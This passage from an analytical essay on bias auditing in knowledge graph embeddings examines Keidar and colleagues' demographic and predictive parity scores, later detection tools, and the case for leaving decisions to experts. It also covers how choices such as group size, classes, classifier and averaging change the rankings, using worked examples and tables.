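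Keidar and colleagues don't give the range of the demographic parity distance, which a reader needs to judge whether 0.60 is large. The range can be derived from the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) defines total variation as half the sum of the absolute differences. The classifier gives each person exactly one profession, so each group's shares add up to 1 and the demographic parity distance is twice the total variation distance. Total variation runs from 0 to 1, so the demographic parity distance runs from 0 to 2, reaching 2 only when the two groups have no predicted profession in common.

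Halving a score also makes it easier to interpret, because the result is the share of one group's predictions that would have to change to match the other group's. For American, half of 0.90 is 0.45, so if the classifier relabelled 45 of the 100 Americans from actor to writer, their predictions would have the same distribution as everyone else's.

The predictive parity distance has a different range. Each profession can contribute a gap of up to 1, regardless of the other gaps, so with six professions the score can reach 6. A score of 0.3 therefore means something different on each measure.

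### Precision in the text, recall in the formula

Keidar and colleagues describe the second measure as precision, but its formula compares recall. To compare precision, y and ŷ would have to be swapped, as in Schwertmann and colleagues' definition. The mismatch can change an audit's result. For the lawyers in the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women, the gap is 0 on precision and 0.40 on recall.

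Either the wording or the formula could be wrong, and the published scores don't show which. Anyone who wants to reuse the scores should check the code Keidar and colleagues released in the public GitHub repository kgbiasdetec, as well as the second version of their paper. If they used the printed formula, the predictive parity scores below are recall gaps.

### Nationality scores highest and gender lowest

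On FB15k-237, Keidar and colleagues scored the three most common relations about people.

| Measure | Relation | TransE | ComplEx | DistMult | RotatE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity distance | nationality | 0.280 | 0.361 | 0.289 | 0.277 |
| | languages | 0.190 | 0.201 | 0.227 | 0.211 |
| | gender | 0.127 | 0.177 | 0.191 | 0.182 |
| Predictive parity distance | nationality | 0.267 | 0.296 | 0.215 | 0.368 |
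| | languages | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | gender | 0.037 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.010 |

Nationality has the highest score on both measures in all four embeddings, and gender always has the lowest on demographic parity distance. Half the demographic parity distance is the average share of a group's predictions that would have to change to match everyone else's. That share is 14% to 18% for nationality and 6% to 10% for gender.

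This supports the complaint about choosing relations by hand. All the studies with bias metrics that Kraft and Usbeck surveyed examined gender, and an auditor who did the same here would have measured the relation with the smallest demographic gap and missed the largest. However, nationality is hardly overlooked, since it appears in the EU Charter and Fisher and colleagues had already compared nationalities. The result therefore shows that a list can lead auditors to prioritize the wrong relations, but not that it leaves out important ones. Given name is a better example of an overlooked relation, and it scored about as high as citizenship on Wikidata5m.

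Nationality's lead may also be partly noise. Small groups differ from everyone else by chance, and a sum of absolute gaps counts all of those differences as bias.

Keidar and colleagues suggest that the biases may come from the data or the classifier, because the pattern is similar across embeddings. That seems right, but the comparison can't separate the two, since they used the same graph and the same kind of classifier each time.

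The row of zeros for languages on the second measure, which Keidar and colleagues report as no detected bias, is harder to accept. If the zeros are real, the classifier found each profession equally often among the speakers of every language with four different embeddings. Real data rarely come out so even, particularly when the predictions vary with language, as the first measure shows. Perhaps the test set had too few people to compare, so the program recorded a zero.

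Keidar and colleagues say only that the table "suggests an investigation into debiasing nationality". They don't call the graph or any of the models unfair. They leave the threshold to future work, and it might come from a statistical significance test. For now the practitioner makes the final decision. Keidar and colleagues hope that a numerical method will reduce the risk of censorship. It may help a little, because other people can recompute a score and challenge a decision based on it, but they can't determine from the table which differences a society should tolerate.

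### Later tools for graphs

Later work on graphs has adopted parts of this approach. BOLD (Bias in Open Linked Data) profiles a graph's data directly, without an embedding or classifier. Users choose entity types and relations, and the program plots how the values are distributed. Dmitriev and colleagues intend it for experts and for people with no programming skills, and they leave users to decide which biases are a problem.

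Dmitriev and colleagues tried the approach on everyone in Wikidata and found that the second most common place of death was the concentration camp Theresienstadt. They attribute the result to the availability of information. A model that fills in missing places of death could learn this pattern and name Theresienstadt too often. Few auditors would have put place of death on a list of sensitive relations, so the example shows the value of looking through many relations, although in this case people did the looking.

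In *EXTRACT*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested whether embeddings reveal personal attributes. They used canonical correlation analysis, which searches for the combination of embedding numbers and the combination of attributes that correlate most strongly with each other. If the correlation is high, the attribute has leaked into the embeddings. On a dataset of film ratings, they found that users' viewing behaviour and preferences revealed their gender, age and occupation.

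An auditor could use this method to rank relations without choosing a target relation or training a profession classifier. A high correlation is a reason to look further, but it doesn't show that a model treats anyone differently, because embeddings may reveal someone's religion even if no prediction depends on it.

Other researchers have gone back to choosing sensitive attributes in advance. *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata* (2025) covers people from 21 regions but only two attributes, gender and age, and leaves ethnicity and religion to future work.

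### Ranking attributes in ordinary tables

The search for unlisted biases has gone further with tabular data, where each person is a row and each attribute a column. *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information* (2026) starts with a ranking much like that of Keidar and colleagues. It measures how unevenly a trained model performs across the values of each non-protected attribute and picks the attribute with the largest disparity. Further attributes should be independent of those already chosen, which makes it more likely that one of them will track a protected trait.

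The program then adjusts the model to reduce the disparity on the chosen attributes. This is meant to help protected groups for which there are no data, but it can work only if the attributes are correlated with protected ones. If the top attribute were field of work, making a model treat botanists and lawyers alike would ruin its predictions of profession without protecting anyone. Keidar and colleagues avoid this by having a person read the ranking before anyone changes the model.

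### Finding groups without demographic data

Holstege and colleagues used the Dutch grant case to test a tool that looks for unfairly treated groups without data on anyone's origin. The tool needs a table of people, an algorithm's decisions about them and a bias metric. Here the metric was whether the algorithm had classed a student as high risk, so the tool looked for violations of demographic parity.

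The tool starts with all the students in one cluster. It splits that cluster in two by grouping students with similar characteristics, then keeps splitting the cluster in which the metric varies most until any further split would make a cluster too small. For the 214,599 students whom the rule scored in 2014, this produced three clusters.

| Cluster | Students | Classed as high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background | Typical students |
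|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% | At university, living far from their parents |
| 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% | In higher professional education |
| 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% | In vocational education, living near their parents |

Holstege and colleagues added data on students' backgrounds afterwards, using totals from the statistics office. The cluster with the most high-risk students also had the largest share of students with a non-European background, so the tool had pointed towards the group that suffered the discrimination.

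This case was easy, however, because the agency's rule used only three characteristics and the tool clustered the students on the same three. In effect, the tool reproduced the rule, including the extra points for vocational students and for those who lived near their parents, which anyone who had read the rule would already have known. The link to origin came entirely from the demographic data. The table's estimates also put only about 35% of the students with a non-European background in Cluster 3, so a remedy limited to that cluster would have missed most of them.

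The statistical safeguards are more useful for screening relations. Holstege and colleagues formed the clusters on 80% of the students and tested the differences on the other 20%, so that a chance pattern in the first group would be unlikely to recur in the second. They also applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. In the earlier example of 225 relations, the correction would tighten the threshold from 1 in 20 to 1 in 4,500 and limit the chance of any false alarm in the whole audit to at most 1 in 20. The drawback is that real biases against small groups, which already have little data, become harder to detect.

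An auditor could apply the same tool to a graph by treating each person's relations as the characteristics and the predicted profession as the decision. Missing facts would probably be a problem, because the clusters might separate people with detailed entries from people with sparse ones. Dmitriev and colleagues found that over 83% of the people in Wikidata had no recorded language and 97% had no recorded religion.

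### Searching combinations of attributes

Scoring relations one at a time can also miss bias against people who belong to a particular combination of groups. Suppose a model predicts "politician" for 10% of Catholic men, 30% of Catholic women, 30% of other men and 10% of other women, and that the four groups are the same size. The rate is 20% for men, women, Catholics and non-Catholics. Gender and religion would both score zero on demographic parity distance, although Catholic women are three times as likely as Catholic men to get the prediction.

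Researchers have built tools to search such combinations for years. *Fairpriori* (2024) describes Themis, from 2017, as one of the earliest. Themis generates combinations of attributes and keeps those whose disparity exceeds a threshold. This is difficult because there can be so many combinations. Němeček and colleagues counted more than five billion subgroups in one set of US census data with 14 protected attributes.

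Their measure, the maximum subgroup discrepancy, compares two sets of people, such as those whom a model predicts to be politicians and those whom it doesn't. For every subgroup S, it takes the subgroup's share of each set, and the score is the largest difference:

maximum subgroup discrepancy = max over S of |share of S in set 1 − share of S in set 2|

In the example, Catholic women make up 37.5% of the predicted politicians and about 22% of everyone else, a difference of 15.6 percentage points. An optimisation program finds the subgroup with the largest difference without checking every subgroup, and in the tests it nearly always finished within ten minutes. The number of people needed to estimate this difference reliably grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, whereas for total variation it can grow exponentially.

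The result is easy to understand because it includes a subgroup as well as a number. But the auditor has to specify the protected attributes first, so the search only automates the choice among their combinations. Small groups also get low scores even when a model excludes them completely. A group that makes up 1% of one set and none of the other scores 0.01.

The open toolkit *humancompatible.detect* (2025) implements this measure and a second method that can say yes or no to whether bias exceeds a given threshold. Keidar and colleagues hoped to offer this kind of output, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

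*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares groups from a list of recorded facts with groups discovered by a program, using a model that diagnoses cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Among the listed groups, Black patients had the largest disparity, with recall 13 percentage points above average and accuracy 3 points below. Among the discovered groups, accuracy ranged from 61% to 92%, perhaps partly because the condition was much more common in some groups than in others.

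In one discovered group, called A5, the model diagnosed an enlarged heart in 98.4% of the patients who had one and 98.3% of those who didn't. An auditor who compared only the recorded groups could easily have missed this failure. "A5" is only a label for a cluster, so a clinician would have to examine the cases to find out what those patients have in common and whether the failure is a matter of fairness.

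## The case for leaving the decision to experts in each setting

Every pope, every five-star general of the United States and every US president has been a man. In *Debiasing Knowledge Graphs* (2018), Janowicz, Yan and colleagues extracted these three groups from DBpedia, added the missing gender facts, and ran a program that searches a graph for if-then rules. The program found, with very high confidence, that if X is a pope, X is male, and found equivalent rules for the generals and the presidents.

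Janowicz and colleagues call all three rules correct, for different reasons. Popes are male by definition. The rank of five-star general is no longer in use, so that rule covers every case and will never produce a new triple. The rule about presidents also fits every case in the data, but Janowicz and colleagues don't want a question-answering system to suggest that only men can become president.

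Separating these cases takes someone who knows what a pope and a president are, because neither a list nor a score can do it. An auditor whose list includes gender would flag all three rules. A score could even rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a classifier predicts these offices perfectly. It never predicts pope or president for a woman, so the gap for each office is the share of men who have held it. There have been more than 260 popes and only 45 presidents, so the popes would add about six times as much to the demographic parity distance, although only the rule about presidents is troubling.

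### Use, place and purpose

Which attributes count as sensitive also varies between countries. Wang (2025) points out in *Identities are not Interchangeable* that Indian law protects people from discrimination by caste but has no specific protection for age, and that South African law covers HIV status. The EU Charter names age but not caste.

Even within one country, which traits count as sensitive depends on the use. Wang criticises a test for language models that looks for discrimination by age, gender and race in decisions ranging from approving a loan to going on a date. A bank that turns people down because of their gender is discriminating, whereas most people choose whom to date partly by gender. The same score could therefore be a problem for a bank but not for a dating site. Wang wants researchers to explain why discrimination on each trait they test would be harmful, and considers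 expertise in the field a useful but not definitive guide to choosing those traits.

A graph's purpose also affects who and what it includes. Janowicz and colleagues compared three databases that all have a class called "theater". GeoNames is meant to hold every theatre that currently exists, DBpedia holds those of cultural or historical interest, and the Getty Thesaurus of Geographic Names holds those that matter for works of art. Someone who knew this would expect the three to differ, but a program that compared their counts could easily report the differences as bias.

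European law leaves much of the decision to judges, even though the Charter supplies a list of protected characteristics. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) reports that judges applying EU non-discrimination law decide case by case which group is at a disadvantage, whom to compare it with, how serious the harm is and which statistics to admit. The law deliberately sets no general threshold for an unlawful disparity. The paper calls this approach "contextual equality" and argues that it is poorly suited to automation. An auditor who takes religion from the Charter's list therefore still has to justify a comparison group and a threshold.

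### Do scores answer the worry about censorship?

Janowicz and colleagues warn that debiasing could become censorship, and add that the social norms behind it may differ between countries. A government that wanted to erase a minority from a public graph could delete the ethnic group relation and call it debiasing.

Keidar and colleagues hope that numerical scores will reduce this risk. Scores can expose a false claim of bias, but a censor's claim may well be true. Ethnic group is probably correlated with occupation in most graphs of people, so a censor could cite an accurate, high score as the reason for deleting the ethnic group relation.

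Keidar and colleagues also give the final decision to a practitioner, and suggest that the practitioner might leave alone the two relations that scored highest on demographic parity distance in Wikidata5m. That is sensible, but the practitioner's norms still determine what gets removed, which was the original worry.

Janowicz and colleagues ask who should get a say and want the research community to discuss the question openly, but they don't propose experts as the answer either. They mainly hope that many graphs from many contributors will partly offset one another's biases.

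### Adding women to the data

Radstok, Chekol and Schäfer (2021) make a firmer argument for experts in *Are knowledge graph embedding models biased, or is it the data*. They believe that researchers have focused too much on changing models when the problem lies in the data, and that an expert should make sure the data represent what the application needs. In one of their examples, Google's and Apple's search assistants wrongly reported in July 2018 that Stan Lee of Marvel Comics had died. The likely source was a Wikidata user's script that had entered his death by mistake, and no change to a model would have corrected it.

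They also distrust automatic debiasing because it can remove only the bias that a detector finds, and a stronger detector might find more. They conclude that "a domain expert must remain in the loop". This argument is incomplete, because an expert can't spot bias in a list of 200 numbers any better than a weak detector can. But an expert can read triples and notice who is missing, which is a reason to work on the data.

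To test this approach, Radstok and colleagues used Wikidata12k, a 38,970-triple extract of Wikidata, and looked up people's genders and occupations in the full graph. The extract had 4,905 men and 717 women. Only 14 of its 1,479 football players were women.

They first tried SMOTE, a standard technique that creates artificial examples by blending existing ones. They embedded the graph and used SMOTE to generate extra embeddings for each combination of gender and occupation, but the predictions stayed unbalanced. They attribute this to the blended embeddings for women falling among the existing ones, which only makes that cluster denser.

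They then added real women from Wikidata, aiming for roughly equal numbers of men and women in each of the five most common occupations. They favoured women who had many of the relations already used in the extract and whose facts pointed to entities already in it. This brought the number of women to 3,610. They trained TransE and DistMult on both versions, took the 100 people each model ranked as most likely to have each occupation, and counted the women. The table shows the percentage of women among people with each occupation in the data and among those the models returned.

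| Occupation | Original data | TransE on original | Enlarged data | TransE on enlarged | DistMult on enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football player | 0.9 | 2.0 | 49.5 | 91.9 | 50.0 |
| Politician | 13.4 | 20.0 | 33.9 | 47.0 | 49.0 |
| Writer | 24.8 | 25.3 | 34.7 | 74.7 | 61.0 |
| Actor | 57.1 | 61.6 | 56.7 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
| Physicist | 1.8 | 2.0 | 26.5 | 44.0 | 58.0 |

The original extract supports their claim about the data. TransE's percentages differ from the data by only 2.6 points on average, so the model mostly reproduced the imbalance in the data. On the enlarged data, the average difference rises to 24.6 points. Women make up just under half of the football players in the data, but 91.9% of those TransE returned. DistMult was trained on the same triples, and 50% of the players it returned were women, so the data alone can't explain TransE's result.

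Radstok and colleagues suspect that the larger number of people made the predictions more variable. This explanation would be more convincing if some percentages had fallen below those in the data, but all ten on the enlarged extract are higher. The way they chose the women may have contributed, because women with many familiar relations could be easier for a model to place, and a group with a slightly better average score can fill most of a top 100 drawn from nearly 3,000 football players.

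They also read the surplus of women as a sign that the model is less biased than the data. But their own test counts a model as biased if it consistently returns either gender more often than the data would suggest, and TransE does this to men on the enlarged extract.

The same treatment of a DBpedia extract produced an error in the other direction. After Radstok and colleagues added women and removed some men, women made up 57.1% of the athletes in the data, but only 45% of those TransE returned and 22% of those DistMult returned.

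Choosing the right relation to correct is therefore not enough. Gender was a reasonable choice for Wikidata12k, but correcting it turned a model that returned almost no women football players into one that returned almost no men. An expert also has to decide what the corrected data should look like. Equal numbers may suit a system that recommends careers but not one that estimates how many professional players are women. In practice, the balance depended partly on how many women were available to add. The number of women across the five occupations rose by 1,720, including 1,413 football players but only 42 physicists, and physicists remained nearly three-quarters male. An expert can set a target for the data but has to retest every model trained on them to see how the correction changed its results.

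Balancing also has a limit. Kraft and Usbeck point out, for example, that Wikidata has no female US presidents to add. They describe a 2022 study by Du and colleagues that added artificial triples instead, with inconsistent effects across occupations. Removing the triples that contributed most to a bias worked better than removing triples at random. Correcting the data can still be worthwhile, since Sasaki found that methods that alter the data before training often improved fairness metrics, whereas methods that alter the training itself tended to improve accuracy.

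### Does the score measure the harm it is named after?

Kraft and Usbeck object to the metrics themselves, using the idea of construct validity from the social sciences. A construct is something people can't observe directly, such as teaching ability or fairness, and have to infer from things they can observe. A measure has construct validity to the extent that it captures the construct in a meaningful and useful way.

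*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses an example from US healthcare to show how a measure can fail. To find the patients who most needed extra care, hospitals used models that predicted each patient's future costs. Black patients had less access to care, so they cost less than white patients with the same needs. Only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black. More accurate predictions would not have solved this, because cost was a poor measure of how much care patients needed.

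Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, and four of them are especially useful for judging bias scores on graphs:

- Face validity means that the results look plausible. Kraft and Usbeck complain that researchers mostly accept a metric if it finds associations that match familiar stereotypes, which is little more than this.
- Content validity means that the measure covers the whole construct. A measure of gender bias would have to include non-binary people and distinguish hostile stereotypes from benevolent ones. The metrics for graphs do neither.
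- Convergent validity means agreement with other measures of the same thing. Several papers compare metrics, but Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a measure nobody has validated creates false security.
- Discriminant validity means that the measure isn't picking up something else. A high score for field of work would fail this test.

Kraft and Usbeck found only one study, by Du and colleagues, that compared a bias metric for graph embeddings with census figures. They link this lack of validation to the fact that papers rarely explain how to interpret a score. Readers therefore can't tell whether a score reflects strong bias, weak bias or chance.

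This is a good argument against assuming that a number called "gender bias" measures gender bias. It is a weaker argument for relying on experts, because an expert's opinion that a relation is harmful is also an attempt to measure something unobservable and also needs validating. Kraft and Usbeck themselves recommend using several quantitative and qualitative measures together and interpreting them in light of the intended use.

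Jacobs and Wallach give a better reason for involving people. They describe fairness as "essentially contested", meaning that people have different and sometimes conflicting ideas of what it is. Two auditors who disagree about whether to compare recall or selection rates may be disagreeing about values, and more data won't resolve that. Jacobs and Wallach want people to argue openly about the values, because those affected by a system can't easily join a dispute about formulas.

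### Cost, consistency and blind spots

The obvious objection is that experts are expensive. An expert who spent ten minutes on each of the 225 relations in Schwertmann and colleagues' dataset would need a full working week. One company could afford that for one product, but leaving the decision to experts in each setting requires another review for every new use and every new country. *Selective Reception* (2026), which builds knowledge graphs from commentaries on a medieval Bible scholar, describes expert checking of graphs as reliable but not scalable. Language models are a cheaper alternative, but the paper cites research from 2025 in which they agreed with experts less than the experts agreed with one another.

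Expert decisions are also harder to repeat than scores. Two experts may disagree about given names, and one expert may change their mind. Wachter and colleagues defend judging each case separately, but warn that in automated systems this can become "runaway subjectivity", which would let companies choose whichever test made them look best. They propose that everyone report the same baseline statistic, conditional demographic disparity, and that judges remain free to interpret it in each case. Auditors of graphs could similarly publish a fixed set of scores and a written reason for each relation they accept or reject, so that other people could challenge poor reasons.

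The most serious objection to relying on experts is that they may overlook the same things as the people who write lists. The staff of the Dutch grant agency presumably knew student finance well, yet they missed the discrimination in their own rule. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that specialists look too narrowly. The researchers showed 26 people without AI expertise a credit-rating model with 20 features and asked which ones mattered for judging whether its results were fair. AI experts who use the same data often pick three: age, gender and whether someone is a foreign worker. The participants chose six on average, and at least one person chose each feature except the size of the loan. Fifteen chose whether the applicant had given a telephone number.

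This was a small study, and a longer list isn't necessarily a better one. Some participants picked the telephone because it seemed irrelevant to repaying a loan, but that doesn't show that it harms any group. Five participants left out gender. Still, the study makes it harder to say who the expert is, since a machine-learning engineer, a loan officer and a rejected applicant know different things about credit.

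Whoever appoints the expert also has power over the result. Kraft and Soulier (2024), in *Knowledge-Enhanced Language Models Are Not Bias-Proof*, recount the philosopher Alison Adam's criticism of Cyc, an early database of common-sense knowledge. Cyc could represent only one view of the world at a time, and its developers, whom Adam described as middle-class, Western, professional men, decided whose view to represent.

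## Human assumptions inside an automatic screen

Keidar and colleagues wanted to stop people from choosing relations by preconception, but they had to make several choices of their own to produce a score. Although nobody has to label nationality as sensitive in advance, someone has to decide which people form a group, which professions to distinguish and how to combine many gaps into one number. Changing any of these decisions can change which relation ranks first.

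| Setting | Choice | Some alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate relations | The most common ones about people | Every relation with enough data, or a legal list |
| Target relation | Profession | Political party, place of education |
| Classes | The 5 or 10 most common professions, plus "other" | More professions, or groups of similar ones |
| Smallest group | 10 appearances in the test set | 50 or 100 |
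| Comparison | Each value against all the others | Every pair of values |
| Classifier | Random forest or a small neural network | Logistic regression |
| Combining the values | Plain average | Average weighted by group size, or the highest score |
| Threshold | None | A fixed score, or a significance test |

Keidar and colleagues made the first seven choices and left the threshold to whoever reads the scores. People who reuse the tool can supply their own embeddings, bias measures and target relation.

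### Relations, target and classes

Keidar and colleagues call for measuring bias across a broad set of relations, but they published scores for only three in FB15k-237 and six in Wikidata5m. They chose common relations, and how common a relation is depends on what editors find easy or important to record. In the dataset that Schwertmann and colleagues built, place of birth has 30 times as many triples as religion. Religion and ethnic group weren't among the six relations scored in Wikidata5m, so neither could have ranked first, however strongly it affected the predictions.

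The target relation also affects the ranking. With profession as the target, the position someone plays on a team had the highest demographic parity distance in Wikidata5m, which is unsurprising because nearly everyone with such a position is an athlete. If an auditor predicted political party instead, team position would be of little use, and citizenship would probably rank first because most parties exist in only one country.

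The choice of classes can hide a gap completely. If the predictions stay the same, merging classes can lower the demographic parity distance but never raise it, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) give figures showing how large this effect can be in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*. They trained a random forest on US census records to sort people into three classes, and compared the shares of men and women it put in each.

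| Predicted class | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|
| Low income, low education | 0.05 |
| Low income, high education | 0.32 |
| High income | 0.27 |

Keidar and colleagues' formula would add these gaps to get about 0.65. If an auditor merged the last two classes into "other", the two remaining classes would each have a gap of 0.05, and the total would fall to 0.10. Retraining the forest on the merged classes reduced the gap further, to 0.02.

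The same could happen with professions. Religion probably matters most for less common professions, such as priest and rabbi. If these two fell into "other", this difference between Catholics and Jews would disappear from the score, while a relation that mainly separated actors from politicians would keep its rank.

### Small groups and "everyone else"

A minimum of ten appearances in the test set is a low threshold. Even if a classifier ignores nationality and predicts each of six classes equally often, its predictions for people of one nationality will differ by chance from its predictions for everyone else, and this difference tends to be larger for smaller groups.

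| People in the group | Average demographic parity distance from chance alone |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 |

On FB15k-237, nationality scored between 0.28 and 0.36. Under these assumptions, groups of 25 to 40 people would produce scores of that size without any bias. The effect is smaller if the classifier predicts a few classes most of the time. Keidar and colleagues don't report the sizes of their groups, so readers can't tell how much of nationality's score is noise. Gender divides people into two large groups, so chance raises its score much less, and a higher cut-off could narrow the gap between the two relations' scores or reverse their order.

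Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same problem in the usual ways of summarising differences between groups. They simulated 5,000 people, split them into 5 to 150 equal groups, and compared six summary measures with the true differences. All six exaggerated the differences, and did so more as the number of groups grew. A model could therefore appear more biased by language than by age just because the data had 40 languages and 15 age bands.

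A higher cut-off reduces the noise but removes more people from the audit. Lum and colleagues warn that this can further marginalise groups that are already marginal. They prefer to keep the small groups and subtract the noise. For the variance between groups, their estimate is:

corrected variance = observed variance − average sampling variance of the groups

For example, if a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of 100 groups of 50 people, the true variance between the groups is zero, but the observed variance will average 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032. The correction removes this excess. When Lum and colleagues applied a version of the correction to census data, apparent differences in recall by race and by age were no longer statistically significant.

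Keidar and colleagues add absolute gaps, so this formula doesn't fit their scores. An auditor could instead shuffle nationalities among the people many times, recompute the score after each shuffle, and subtract the average shuffled score from the real one.

Comparing each value with all the others also distorts the scores. In the earlier example of 300 people, the French had the lowest score, 0.30, because they were compared with Poles and Americans combined. The classifier labelled Poles actors less often than the French, and Americans far more often. Comparing the French with Americans alone gives 0.80.

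The comparison also gives lower scores to relations recorded in more detail. Suppose a classifier predicts actor for everyone born in the north of a country and writer for everyone born in the south, and the two regions have equal populations. If the graph stores birthplaces by region, place of birth scores 2.0, the maximum. If it stores them as ten equally large towns in each region, the same predictions score only about 1.05, because people born in each town are compared with everyone else, including those born in the other nine towns in the same region. With TransE on Wikidata5m, place of birth scored 0.52 and citizenship 0.53, so the level of detail could easily have determined which ranked higher.

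### What a weak classifier does to the score

Keidar and colleagues report both accuracy and balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average recall across the classes, so a classifier can't score well on it by always choosing the most common class.

| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy of random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | 6 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.33–0.36 | 0.17 |
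| Wikidata5m | 11 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.44–0.61 | 0.09 |

Even the classifier Keidar and colleagues used for Wikidata5m is unclear. They write in the main text that they used a random forest for both datasets, but in the appendix they report a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network, for Wikidata5m.

A weak classifier can make a bias look smaller. Suppose it gives the recorded profession for a fraction q of the people and guesses at random for the rest. The guesses follow the same distribution in every group, so the demographic parity distance is q times the distance in the recorded professions. A balanced accuracy of 0.34 with six classes corresponds to a q of about 0.21, and 0.61 with eleven classes corresponds to about 0.57. Two groups whose recorded professions differed by 1.0 would score about 0.21 with the first classifier and 0.57 with the second. This could explain part of the difference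 between nationality's score of 0.28 on FB15k-237 and citizenship's 0.53 on Wikidata5m, both with TransE.

Schwertmann and colleagues found an extreme case in which a model looked fair on precision because it was nearly always wrong for both men and women. Their TransE model had an average precision of 4.3% for men and 4.2% for women, a gap of almost zero.

Real classifiers don't guess at random, however, and a weak one can also exaggerate the distance. Suppose 60% of Americans and 40% of everyone else are actors, and all the others are writers. The distance in the recorded professions is 0.4. A classifier that can detect only whether someone is American does best by labelling every American an actor and everyone else a writer. It is right 60% of the time, but the distance in its predictions is 2.0.

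The classifier may lower the score for one relation and raise it for another, depending on what information it can extract from the embeddings. An auditor who switched from a random forest to a neural network could therefore get a different ranking from the same graph.

Das, Guda and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity matters*, object to the demographic parity distance partly for this reason. They argue that it depends heavily on the classifier and the number of classes, which limits what it can explain, and that it reflects bias in the recorded facts more than in the embeddings. The examples above support the first objection. The second objection matters less to an auditor looking for bias in the graph itself.

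Das and colleagues used translational likelihood instead of the classifier, so their experiments don't show how much the classifier matters. Their scores still depend on the embedding model.

### Averages and thresholds

A plain average can hide a badly treated group. Suppose one relation has two values that each score 0.6, so its average is 0.6. Another has twenty values, one scoring 1.5 and the rest 0.1, so its average is (1.5 + 19 × 0.1) / 20 = 0.17. The screen would rank the first relation far above the second, although one group in the second fares much worse than either group in the first.

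Weighting the values by group size doesn't solve this. If the twenty groups are equally large, the weighted average is the same as the plain one. If the group that scores 1.5 contains only 1% of the people, the weighted average is 0.01 × 1.5 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.11, which is lower than the plain average.

| Way of combining the values | Two values | Twenty equal groups | Twenty groups, the worst-scoring with 1% of the people |
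|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Average weighted by group size | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Highest score | 0.60 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

A larger group would get more weight, but in this example the group can't exceed about 7% of the people. Above that, it would be a big enough part of "everyone else" to push some of the other scores above 0.1. The weighted average therefore can't exceed about 0.19.

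Grazioso and colleagues report the largest gap between any two groups, following the philosopher John Rawls's principle of judging a system by how it treats the worst-off. The highest score wouldn't overlook the group in the example, but it is the most likely to pick out a tiny group that differs by chance. Weighting scores by group size limits the noise from small groups, which is why Kearns and colleagues did so when searching for unfairly treated subgroups, but it also makes serious harm to a small minority count for little.

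Keidar and colleagues give no reason for using a plain average. Schwertmann and colleagues object that they also don't discuss how this choice affects the meaning of the score. The objection is fair, since a relation that scores 0.17 could have twenty mildly affected groups or one badly affected group, which call for different responses. Schwertmann and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing only men and women, but they accept that an audit of more groups would need an interpretable way of averaging. Publishing the score for every value alongside the average would solve much of the problem.

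Small changes in the threshold would also change how many relations are flagged. With TransE on Wikidata5m, a threshold of 0.50 would flag five of the six relations, 0.55 three and 0.60 two. An auditor could instead use a significance test, following Cherian and Candès. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) describes their work as treating a fairness audit as many hypothesis tests at once. But significance depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the gap. In a graph with millions of people, almost every relation might show a significant gap, and someone would still have to decide which gaps were large enough to matter.

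### Varying the settings

Defenders of the screen can reply that its assumptions are at least explicit. Another auditor can change the minimum group size from 10 to 100 and rerun the code, whereas someone who picks relations by hand may not know which preconceptions guided the choice. This is a good reply only if auditors vary the settings and publish the results.

Keidar and colleagues' own scores allow a small test, because each of the four embedding models yields a ranking of the six Wikidata5m relations by demographic parity distance.

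| Relation | TransE | ComplEx | DistMult | RotatE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| position played on team | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| sport | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| given name | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| country of citizenship | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| languages spoken | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| place of birth | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The same two relations rank first and second with every model, but a practitioner might leave those alone. The order of the other four varies by model. Keidar and colleagues suggest that a practitioner might debias only given name, which ranks above citizenship with three of the models but below it with RotatE. RotatE also had the least accurate classifier, so either the embeddings or the classifier could explain the difference.

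A full test would vary all the settings together. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, show how to do this with a multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which researchers list the reasonable options for every decision and run every combination. They trained 61,440 models to predict which low-income people in the United States had public health insurance, and evaluated each model in 28 ways. They varied which people to include, whether to drop small racial groups, and whether to compare the largest group with everyone else or to compare every pair.

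Simson and colleagues used a fairness metric that runs from 0 to 1. For 94.51% of the models, changing only the evaluation moved the score by at least 0.9. Part of that range probably comes from tiny groups, since the smallest made up 0.01% of the data and the metric takes the largest difference between any two groups. Even so, someone who wanted to present an unfair model as fair could usually have found an evaluation that made it look fair. The researchers call this "fairness hacking".

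An auditor could apply the method to the screen with the following options:

| Setting | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Target relation | Profession, political party | 2 |
| Classes | 5, 10 or 20, plus "other" | 3 |
| Classifier | Random forest, neural network, logistic regression | 3 |
| Embedding model | TransE, ComplEx, DistMult, RotatE | 4 |
| Smallest group | 10, 50 or 100 people | 3 |
| Comparison | Each value against the others, every pair | 2 |
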